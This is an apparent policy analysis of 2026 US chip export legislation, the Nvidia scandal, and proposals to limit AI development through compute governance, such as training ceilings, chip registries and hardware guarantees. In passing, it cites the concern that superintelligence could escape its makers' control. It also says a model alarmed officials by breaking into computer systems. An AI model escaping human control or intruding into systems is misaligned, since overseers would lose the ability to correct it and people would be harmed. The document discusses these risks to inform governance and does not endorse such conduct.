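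The bill would end existing licences for covered chips when it became law, cancelling BIS's approvals for about 880,000 chips, except any already delivered. The Commerce Department would then have to refuse new applications until 14 days after the administration sent Congress a national strategy for staying ahead of China in AI. This would give a president who wanted to sell chips a reason to finish the strategy quickly, an incentive that most reports required by Congress lack.

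Reports differ on how long the ban on the best chips would last. Eastland gives at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe the updated version as a permanent ban. Both may be right, because the ban in the January text has no end date, but officials may change the thresholds that define it 24 months after they submit the strategy. In another text of the bill, the interval is 18 months. In July, a Punchbowl News report, reposted by Senator Jim Banks's office as *Tech* (2026), described the same change as shortening the ban from two years to 18 months. If the final version keeps this structure, the ban will be permanent, but officials could narrow it after 18 months. The negotiators had not published their text by 4 December.

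The six-month difference matters because Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029. If he signed the bill on 20 December 2026 and submitted the strategy on 1 March 2027, a 24-month freeze would last until 1 March 2029, after he had left office. An 18-month freeze would end on 1 September 2028, leaving him more than four months to raise the thresholds. Under the January text he would still need the agreement of other departments, 30 days of consultation with Congress, an updated strategy, and a finding that the change would not harm national security, though his own appointees would make that finding.

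### Three hundred resolutions and no blocked sale

The review of H200-class chips copies the arms-sale review in the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. The State Department must notify Congress of a major arms sale 30 days before approving it, or 15 days for NATO members and certain other allies. Members can then introduce a joint resolution of disapproval. According to Khawam, they have introduced about 300 since the 1970s without blocking a sale.

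A joint resolution needs the president's signature, and the president normally wants the sale. Suppose the Commerce Department told Congress in June 2027 that it planned to license 50,000 H200s for Alibaba. Both chambers could vote to block the licence within the 30 days, and Trump could veto their resolution. Overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, so they would need up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to join them. Congress cannot drop the requirement for a signature, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that it may not cancel executive decisions by its own vote.

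Congress has nevertheless had more influence over arms sales than the 300 failures show, mostly before it receives formal notice of a sale. The State Department usually shows the committees a proposed sale in confidence 20 to 40 days before that notice. Committee staff ask who will use the weapons and can request classified briefings. If a committee's chair or senior minority member places a hold on the sale, the department generally does not send the formal notice until they have settled the matter. The count of resolutions leaves out the sales that an administration gave up or changed at this stage, which are the cases where Congress had the most effect.

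Holds have no legal force, however. In 2019 the first Trump administration used an emergency clause to bypass Congress and sell arms to Saudi Arabia. In February 2025 the second Trump administration sent Congress formal notice of $8 billion in arms sales to Israel despite a committee hold. Members could respond only with another resolution. Presidents usually respect holds because a public fight can embarrass the buyer and ignoring Congress too often may provoke it into passing stricter laws. After the Saudi sales, members of both parties threatened to abolish the emergency clause.

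Khawam doubts that the same habits would develop for chips, since the bill aims to constrain an administration that opposes the bill's policy. His doubt is reasonable, but the new Congress may give the administration more reason to cooperate. The notices would go to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees, which Democrats will control from January 2027. Their chairs will be able to issue subpoenas and hold up other things the administration wants.

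Notice would also have some value even without a hold. BIS had approved the sale of 150,000 chips to Tencent by May 2026, but the public did not learn of it until Mast released the records in November. Under the bill, committee members would have known at least a month before BIS issued the licence, while they could still object. Whether they could tell the public would depend on how the administration classified the notice.

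### From a committee vote to the defence bill

Mast's committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act on 21 January 2026 by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies and American Compass, two conservative groups, endorsed it. Some AI developers also favoured restrictions, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compared selling the chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. AI companies also have a commercial interest in restrictions, because Chinese competitors would use the chips. A Senate version followed on 30 April, with two Republican and three Democratic cosponsors, according to AIP's *AI OVERWATCH Act of 2026* (2026).

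By then the House Foreign Affairs Committee had also approved the Chip Security Act, which deals with tracking exported chips, and it later approved the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking machines. None of the three bills was likely to get its own Senate vote before the end of the year, so their supporters turned to the defence bill. In June Mast and Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered the AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security acts as amendments in the House, but the defence bill the House passed contained nothing comparable.

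The Senate looked more promising. In mid-July Punchbowl reported that all three bills would be in the "manager's amendment", a package of changes that the senators in charge of a bill assemble and usually offer together. A provision in the package therefore has the support of senior members. In the statement *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, Giovanni Rocco of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called the amendment a major step.

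But the Senate never took up its bill. On 14 July, the day before the Punchbowl report appeared, a motion to begin debate failed by 50 votes to 46, ten short of the 60 it needed, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Democrats voted against it because of the bill's cost and the war with Iran, which had begun in February. CBS News emphasised the war in *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). The House passed its own bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to Gungor and Guldogan's *US House passes defense authorization bill* (2026), although MeriTalk gives 219 to 206. The Senate withdrew its motion the next day, according to the legislative tracking service BillTrack50 (2026).

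Neither chamber had therefore approved any of the three chip measures as part of a defence bill when autumn began. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) described them in November as already part of the Senate version, but they were still in an amendment the Senate had not voted on (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

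### Nvidia's crisis and an agreement on 3 December

Lau and colleagues describe a crisis at Nvidia that began on 29 October, when The New York Times reported on Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, the cloud company suspected of smuggling chips. In their account, the newspaper said that American intelligence officials considered her a Chinese intelligence asset and that she was close to Jensen Huang. China's foreign ministry called the allegation unfounded. They write that Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair on 8 November and resigned four days later, and that the board reinstated him on 23 November after Trump and Vice President JD Vance lobbied its directors.

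Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections on 3 November. On 9 November Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker in January, said he would work to keep the chip provisions in the final defence bill. Mike Johnson, the current Republican speaker, also backed adding chip restrictions. The same day, Mast disclosed that the White House had contributed provisions on Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres to the AI OVERWATCH Act. Officials also gave technical comments on the MATCH Act, but Trump endorsed none of the bills.

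Huang testified in private to two House committees on 1 December. Mast said afterwards that Huang had shown "a willful blindness" to the national security importance of his chips. Nvidia's general counsel testified the next day, and members said he had contradicted Huang, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). At a public hearing on 3 December, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that until recently he had not seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly enough. The chairman, Tim Scott, a South Carolina Republican, told people who wanted bipartisanship that they had found it (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

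Shortly before he opened that hearing, Scott agreed to let the three bills go into the final defence package. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, so his was the last approval needed. Eastland based this account on people who would not give their names because the talks were private. They also said the bills had changed very little.

Congress had not passed the defence bill by 4 December. The day before, Senate Republican leader John Thune had taken the first step toward a Senate vote by filing a motion to end debate on an empty bill. He planned to fill it with temporary government funding and possibly the defence and farm bills. Funding was due to run out on 11 December, and he hoped to release a text that weekend (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill*).

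Iran was still the main obstacle. Democrats wanted to cut off money for offensive operations in exchange for extra funds to replace munitions. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican on the Appropriations Committee, said negotiators were "90% there" and were waiting for the White House. He said a demand to defund the American blockade of Iranian ports would have caused a shutdown, and that Democrats had backed away from it. He also acknowledged that a Trump veto would disrupt the negotiations, according to Jewish Insider's *Congressional Republicans receptive to a deal with Dems* (2026). If Trump vetoed a combined bill because of Iran, he would also stop the chip provisions, whatever he thought of them. Any bill still unfinished on 3 January would expire.

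### Why 2026 went differently

The White House seems to have had the most influence on whether these provisions became law. In two earlier cases, in 2018 and 2025, the Senate voted for a chip or export provision, but negotiators later dropped it.

| Measure | Vote before the final negotiations | White House | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewed ban on sales to ZTE, 2018 | Senate, in its defence bill | Lobbied against it | Dropped |
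| GAIN AI Act, 2025 | Senate, in its defence bill | Opposed it | Dropped |
| AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH acts, 2026 | Neither chamber, in a defence bill | Suggested changes without endorsing the bills | Negotiators agreed to include them, final vote pending on 4 December |

Three cases cannot settle the matter, and they do not explain why the White House held back in 2026. Several explanations are possible.

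Sponsors of the bills repeatedly cited the Nvidia scandal, which may well have reduced how much the company could lobby. Nvidia had been the most effective opponent of the GAIN AI Act, and its chief executive was now under questioning by the committees whose consent the bills needed. But the scandal cannot have created the support for the bills, because senior senators had put all three in their amendment in July, more than three months before the first report about Huang, and the 42 to 2 vote came six months before that. The scandal probably made it harder to remove the provisions quietly at the end. The White House may also have begun to change its position before the scandal. BIS issued its rule on rented computing power in mid-November, less than three weeks after the scandal broke, and a rule that complicated would be hard to write in that time.

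The midterm results are consistent with the outcome but explain less of it than the scandal does. After the election, opponents such as Nvidia and the administration could not expect better terms by waiting, because the new Congress could write stricter provisions into next year's bill. But Democrats had supported chip limits before the election, and the chairmen who approved the bills in 2026 were Republicans. Democrats could also have decided to wait until January and claim the credit.

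Another possible cause is what Trump did between the two defence bills. When negotiators considered the GAIN AI Act, opponents of chip sales were warning about what the administration might allow. A year later they could point to licences for hundreds of thousands of H200s, some for companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The committee voted in January, less than a week after BIS published the H200 rule, and Khawam treats the bill as a direct response to the rule. The timing fits this explanation, which accounts for the broad support in Congress but not for the White House's silence.

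That silence may be partly due to what the bill bans. Trump has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips, so a ban on them would block little that he wanted. The GAIN AI Act, by contrast, would have interfered with sales he had not ruled out.

Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argued that Trump would have to sign the defence bill with almost anything in it, because he wanted more defence spending and money for the Iran war, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). The argument is stronger if Thune combines the bill with government funding, because the bill authorises programmes but does not by itself fund them. But Trump vetoed a defence bill in December 2020. In the same report, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, put the chance that at least a couple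 of the measures would pass at up to 65 percent.

### Rigid rules, lost customers and the president's powers

Critics object that thresholds in a statute go out of date. Ordinary desktops soon exceeded the 2,000 MTOPS limit on computers, and Congress took fourteen years to undo its mistake on satellites. Khawam argues that the outright ban on restricted chips can outlast the reasons for it because Congress has to act to remove it, whereas a review process can adapt to circumstances that nobody foresaw. He suggests that a policy of reviewing these sales too, with informal holds and no emergency waiver, might last longer.

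The bill is more flexible than the satellite law, because officials could change the thresholds after the freeze, but more rigid than the computer rule, whose limit presidents kept raising. That may be a reasonable compromise. An outdated threshold would also do less harm under this bill, because it would block sales only to countries such as China and Russia. A review of frontier chips would not block any sale that a determined president wanted. People who think the best chips must never go to China therefore have good reason to prefer the ban, even if it is somewhat rigid.

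The satellite law is the best evidence for the objection that controls drive customers away. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman who voted in 1998 to move satellites to the munitions list regrets the result. Foreign manufacturers developed their own supply chains and advertised satellites free of American parts. He warns that the three chip bills could have the same effect, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

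Huawei's growth is real, but the figure counts chips regardless of how powerful they are, and Huawei's are much weaker than Nvidia's. Huawei also grew while Washington was approving H200s and Beijing was keeping most of them out, so American export bans cannot be the whole cause. The comparison with satellites is weaker for the AI OVERWATCH Act than for the other two bills. The 1998 law burdened sales to allies, who switched to other suppliers. The AI OVERWATCH Act would restrict sales to adversaries and make some sales elsewhere easier, by letting approved American cloud companies install chips in most other countries without certain licences. The former congressman's warning applies better to the MATCH Act, which would put pressure on allied toolmakers, and the Chip Security Act, which would attach tracking to chips sold to friendly buyers.

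The argument over presidential authority was louder. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, endorsed a post that called the AI OVERWATCH Act an attack on the president's control over chip exports. In January about a dozen conservative influencers published very similar criticisms within two days, and two posts contained the same typo. Model Republic, a publication that studied the posts, linked several accounts to a public relations company but did not identify who paid for the campaign. Mast blamed Nvidia, which has not confirmed any connection.

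One of the influencers, Laura Loomer, argued that Jeffries could use the bill to approve sales to China after a Democratic victory. The bill lets Congress block sales but not approve them, and a blocking resolution needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The constitutional objection is not much stronger. Article I gives Congress power over foreign commerce, and the president controls exports because Congress delegated that power to him. No court has struck down the arms-sales review that the bill relies on.

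A better version of the objection is that a ban in statute would take away some of the president's bargaining power, since he can now offer or withhold chips in exchange for rare earths. Beijing has denounced all three bills, and the truce with China is due to end on 10 January 2027, perhaps only weeks after Trump signs them. Supporters would answer that this loss of flexibility is the purpose of the bill, since they don't think national security controls should be traded for concessions. It could even help a president in talks, because he could truthfully tell Xi that he has no authority to offer Blackwells. The cancelled H200 licences would be more awkward, although they are not among the measures that the truce formally suspends.

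### The TikTok law

In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, to sell the app's American business by 19 January 2025. Unlike most chip bills, it won large majorities in both parties and the president's signature, as part of a package of foreign aid. Companies that kept distributing or hosting the app after the deadline risked fines of up to $5,000 per user. The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certified that a sale was well under way. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before the deadline, whereas judges had blocked Trump's attempt to ban the app by emergency order in 2020.

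On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the TikTok law. He renewed that instruction several times during the year, well beyond the 90 days the law allowed. Apple and Google had removed TikTok from their app stores when the deadline passed, but restored it in February after the attorney general assured them they would face no penalty. Few people could show the personal harm needed to sue, and no court forced the president to act. A deal that gave American and allied investors most of the business and left ByteDance with just under a fifth closed in January 2026, a year late.

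The sale eventually happened, and the threat of a ban probably helped bring it about. But the president decided when the law would apply and which deal satisfied it, even though Congress had written the deadline into the statute.

Trump would have more trouble declining to enforce a ban on chip exports than he had with the TikTok ban. Nvidia ships valuable goods that customs officers can inspect, and violating export controls is a crime. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so a later administration could prosecute a sale that Trump had informally allowed in 2027. Apple and Google accepted a similar risk, but they were protecting an app that about 170 million Americans used. Nvidia would risk prosecution for sales to China that it has told investors not to expect.

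The three bills also differ in how much they depend on officials to act. The AI OVERWATCH Act's ban works even if BIS does nothing, because an exporter without a licence may not ship. The Chip Security Act works only if the Commerce Department writes requirements for location checks, and the department was years late in listing the emerging technologies that the 2018 ECRA required it to identify. The MATCH Act requires officials to judge whether each ally has matched American controls. A president who wanted to avoid a quarrel with the Netherlands could have them accept modest Dutch rules as sufficient, and members of Congress who disagreed could do little except hold hearings and threaten the department's budget.

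## Proposals to limit AI development itself through control of chips

The three chip bills in the defence package would restrict what China can buy and help officials track exported chips, but would leave American companies free to train models of any size. Some researchers want governments to use the same chokepoints in the chip supply chain to limit or supervise AI development everywhere, including in the United States. Most of them worry about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every mental task, which they think its makers could not control. Opinion on the danger varies widely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to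 outperform people at all tasks.

### Chips in exchange for inspection

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, the most modest of these proposals, is modelled on a rule in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that forbids members to export nuclear material to countries that have not accepted safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agreement would create an International AI Agency to set standards for national AI regulators and check that they met them. Members would sell large numbers of advanced chips only to countries that passed.

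If Saudi Arabia wanted 50,000 chips for a national data centre, it would first need rules on how its developers assess and report large training runs, and the agency would have to certify that those rules worked. If Saudi Arabia did not meet these requirements, chip companies in member countries would have to refuse the order until it did. Belfield thinks a refusal would hurt the country quickly, because chips become outdated within a few years and a country cannot stay competitive on a stockpile.

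He would build up to this in four phases:

1. Companies report each transfer of an advanced chip to a registry. Six companies would be enough to start it (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta).
2. The registry names a responsible holder for every chip, who must answer for it if it disappears. Auditors make random checks.
3. Manufacturers add security features to new chips, such as location checks or a component that slows the chip down unless it keeps receiving a signed permit.
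4. Members withhold chips from countries outside the inspection system.

Belfield's proposed agency would at first need agreement only from the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield expected it to begin without China because of general rivalry, Chinese anger at export controls and fears of espionage. Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), would instead start with the United States, China and every other country that has advanced chip factories. He would also have chips report their use directly to an international agency.

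ECRA could provide the legal basis for much of Belfield's plan. BIS already licenses the chips and requires monthly reports on some shipments. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule included a small version of the bargain by offering larger quotas to countries that signed security agreements.

Belfield wrote in 2024 that the chip controls had enough bipartisan support in the United States to continue for the foreseeable future. They have continued, but the United States now licenses H200s for Chinese companies without asking China to regulate its AI developers. Saudi Arabia could reasonably object to stricter terms. The United States might also fail the inspection, because Trump revoked the order that required American developers to report their largest training runs.

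Belfield acknowledges that importers could resent a system that divides countries into trusted and untrusted, a complaint critics also make about the nuclear treaty. He also expects the work to take years or decades. The IAEA was founded in 1957, but its members did not agree on a model for inspections until the early 1970s.

### A ceiling on training

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want to stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. Their draft treaty limits the number of operations a developer may use to train a model.

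| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | Developers need no approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Inspectors must approve and monitor the training, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ | The treaty bans it |
| Further training of a model that already exists, above 10²³ | The treaty bans it |

The ceiling is low, at a tenth of the level where the EU's AI Act imposes extra duties. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute as the ceiling would allow. People could keep using existing models.

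To enforce the ceiling, governments would have to find the world's AI chips and move nearly all of them into monitored data centres. Nobody could keep a group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s anywhere else. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would reach well beyond the largest AI companies. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives the time that the largest unmonitored group would need to reach the ceiling:

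16 × 989 × 10¹² ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds, or two years

That assumes the chips run at full speed day and night. The same group would pass 10²² operations in about a week, so the limit on group size protects the ceiling much better than it protects the approval rule.

Better algorithms would make both less effective over time. Scher and colleagues estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer need approval. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. They admit restricting research is normally a bad idea, but think it is feasible here because only thousands or tens of thousands of people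 have the necessary skills. Inspectors would interview researchers, and governments would protect whistleblowers.

The United States and China would lead the agreement through a joint council, and each could use its own intelligence agencies to check the other's compliance. Other countries would join for the benefits or face sanctions. Members would refuse to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out, and in an extreme case could act to disrupt a forbidden project. China's participation is essential because Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the closest Chinese competitor would catch up in about six months.

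They list serious drawbacks, including that the United States would lose its lead, useful AI would go unbuilt, and inspections might expose secrets. Whether those drawbacks are worth accepting depends mainly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is, and on whether researchers could learn to control superintelligence in a much shorter pause.

Existing American law covers only part of the plan. BIS could refuse exports to countries outside the treaty, and the draft already measures chips with BIS's formula for TPP. But ECRA regulates exports, so it would not cover an American company training a model in Texas. A domestic ceiling on training would almost certainly need a new statute or a treaty, and a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate. A president could sign an executive agreement without the Senate, but the next president could abandon it just as easily. Scher and colleagues say the political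 will does not exist, and suggest starting with smaller steps that build confidence between governments.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding limits on how many advanced chips factories may produce and building a cap into each chip that stops it from exceeding a set amount of computation.

### Chips that a rival could trust

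A location check shows where a chip is but not what it is computing. To monitor the computation, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes sealing a second processor into the same casing as the AI chip. This processor would observe the chip's work and issue signed statements about it, for example that the chip had not been used in a training run above an agreed size. It could also be set to block work that broke the agreed rules.

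China would have little reason to trust a device designed in California. Its regulators had already questioned Nvidia about a possible off-switch in the H20, and Aarne and Petrie note long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that rivals could jointly examine an existing design or develop a new one, justifying every choice to each other. If that proved impossible, each side could build its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock whenever the two processors disagreed, so neither side would have to trust the other's part.

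An international body would have to keep a registry of chip factories, chips and data centres, and watch the guarantee processors being made. It would also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If it tested one in a thousand and a saboteur had altered a thousand, the chance of finding at least one would be:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

With only a hundred altered devices, the chance of detection would drop to about 10 percent. A secret frontier training run would take tens of thousands of chips, so sampling would very probably expose it. Stealing a finished model might take only one altered device, which sampling would almost certainly miss.

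The countries that make AI chips would have to require the device, and the main rivals would have to accept its design. BIS could probably require the device in American chip exports as a licence condition, but not in chips sold in the United States.

The technology is also years away. Ansari assessed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most needed to check compliance with a treaty are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If the work began in January 2027, the system would be ready between mid-2032 and early 2035.

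Inspectors could already use cruder methods, such as checking cloud companies' billing records and electricity use. In one set of tests, software recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, but the data centres were cooperating. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. Ansari argues that governance hardware need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find. Nuclear inspections work to a similar standard.

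### How governments could lose the option

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they decided to later. He works at the same institute as Scher and colleagues and uses their treaty as his model. He lists 15 developments that would make restraint harder and rates four as reversible, six as difficult to reverse and five as almost impossible to reverse. Of the 15, the five below depend most on the chip supply chain or on politics.

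| Development | Barnett's rating | Events by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments lose track of existing chips | Difficult | Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025 |
| Chip production becomes harder to track as it spreads | Difficult | Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in six months, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier |
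| Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed | Almost impossible | DeepSeek trained a strong model on about 2,000 of Nvidia's weaker chips |
| AI companies gain political influence | Reversible | Nvidia helped defeat the GAIN AI Act in 2025, but congressional leaders agreed to three chip bills in 2026 |
| Geopolitical change makes agreement harder | Difficult | The United States and China went from a tariff war to an AI dialogue in about eighteen months |

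The smuggling estimate suggests that "difficult" may be too optimistic for chips already in China. Divided into groups of 16, the smuggled chips would fill about 41,000 sites, each small enough to escape the monitoring that Scher and colleagues propose. Belfield is right that old chips lose their value in a race for the best model, but they can do the training that a fixed ceiling forbids as well as when they were new. An untracked stockpile therefore threatens a ceiling for much longer than it threatens Belfield's agreement.

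China's growing production would matter a great deal if China stayed out of an agreement, but less if it joined, since inspectors could then watch its chip factories as they would TSMC's. Barnett recommends that governments allow chipmaking equipment to go only to countries likely to accept inspection. By 2026, however, China had already bought hundreds of DUV machines.

Barnett's rating of algorithmic progress is hard to dispute, because nobody can withdraw a method that researchers around the world have read. Estimates of how much algorithmic progress reduces the computing power needed each year range from threefold to sixtyfold. At sixtyfold, the gap between the approval threshold and the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose would close in under fourteen months instead of four years.

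Nvidia's defeat in the negotiations over the defence bill only loosely fits Barnett's view that company influence is reversible. He was mainly thinking of AI developers who would lobby against limits on their own work. The 2026 bills restrict a chip company's foreign sales, not the work of American AI developers, some of whom supported the bills. An unplanned scandal also weakened Nvidia, so its defeat is weak evidence about whether a government could reduce a company's influence on purpose.

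Relations between Washington and Beijing have improved faster than a rating of "difficult" might suggest. But Barnett fears deeper changes, in which AI development spreads to more countries, states stop following either power, or the two go to war. The Dutch quarrel with Washington over ASML is a mild example of an ally refusing to follow, and no event has yet tested his other fears.

Barnett considers the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model "almost impossible" to reverse. Once such a model exists, a handful of chips can run it. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, so a government could not prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. Barnett therefore wants governments to build ways to enforce restraint before anyone trains such a model. He concedes that nobody knows where the points of no return lie. A government that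 waited would not know whether it was already too late, so his case for acting early is reasonable as a precaution but hard to test.

Barnett recommends that small buyers rent computing power from a few large cloud companies instead of owning chips, because officials can monitor a few large data centres. This conflicts with American policy. In 2026 the United States licensed H200s for delivery to China, where it cannot easily inspect them, and then restricted Chinese companies from renting chips elsewhere. A government that wanted to track chips would have reason to refuse the deliveries and allow the rentals.

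### Do export controls help or hinder an agreement?

Export controls could help an agreement to limit AI development because they have already created much of the oversight it would need. Officials have a common measure of chip speed, companies must check their customers, and Nvidia now tracks the location of some chips abroad. Controls on chipmaking equipment also slow the spread of chip factories. In a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic listed chip export controls among policies that "preserve optionality" until governments are ready to do more, but added that such policies were not enough.

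Amodei has also argued that controls make a race less dangerous. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he said that supporting export controls and worrying about a race "aren't really opposed", because he was worried about the United States and China being equally matched. On this view, a country with a comfortable lead can safely slow down. However, it may choose to use the lead in other ways. Anthropic's policy paper on the two countries in 2028 defends the controls as a way to protect democracies' lead in AI. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the June essay also called for a coalition of democracies that would share supply chains and deny them to adversaries. China would have little reason to expect such a coalition to slow down once it was safely ahead.

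The strongest evidence that controls hinder cooperation comes from the first formal AI talks between the American and Chinese governments, held in Switzerland in 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reported, citing four people who attended, that Chinese officials dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally regarded any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

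Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that controls push activity out of sight when governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative. One example is a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months. The H200 licences partly test this argument because they gave Chinese companies a supervised way to buy, but Beijing kept most of the chips out. On 20 November 2026 Bessent attributed the "paucity of orders" to China's effort to build its own supply chain, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The supervised alternative may have come too late to change China's course.

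Yet in November 2024, two years into the chip controls, the two governments agreed in Peru to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Talks resumed in 2026 mainly because Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, alarmed officials in both capitals with its ability to break into computer systems. Shared fear seems to have mattered more than the state of the chip dispute.

None of those agreements required either side to inspect the other's chips, and the export controls would probably do the most harm to inspection. BIS's records cover American technology, and they are best where China is not the buyer. Inspectors would need Chinese cooperation to track Huawei's chips and smuggled ones. The controls therefore make chips easier to track in most of the world but harder to track in China, whose consent Scher and colleagues consider essential. A president who is willing to trade the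 controls away also weakens them as the basis of a safety agreement, because if the United States will ease a control in exchange for rare earths, China can doubt that the control was ever about safety.

### The US-China dialogue and the calls to slow down

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Greek technology site InfoCom reported that the announcement did not define which incidents would justify a warning or what information the governments would share. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first need its own system requiring companies to report incidents.

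In a November speech, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. After the Shenzhen meeting, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

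The published accounts mention no limits on training, no chip registry and no inspections. Each government would learn only what the other chose to report about its AI systems. Barnett suggests the two countries could next exchange the locations of their major data centres, which would build some trust and give any later inspectors a place to start. That doesn't look likely soon. Chris McGuire, who favours denying China chips, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear.

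Chips remained a separate dispute. In Shenzhen, Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control, while his foreign and commerce ministries objected to the new rule on rented computing power, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

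AI companies began calling for restraint the same autumn. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators can examine only companies that let them in and cannot tell Washington what is running in a Chinese data centre, so global cooperation would still need some way of checking chips or their use.

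No legislature appears to have voted on a training ceiling or on an agreement like Belfield's. As of September 2026, the US Senate still had no timetable for a vote on the proposed ban on superintelligence. The closest measure with a realistic chance of becoming law is the Chip Security Act, but it would not track chips that stay in the United States, which has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters.
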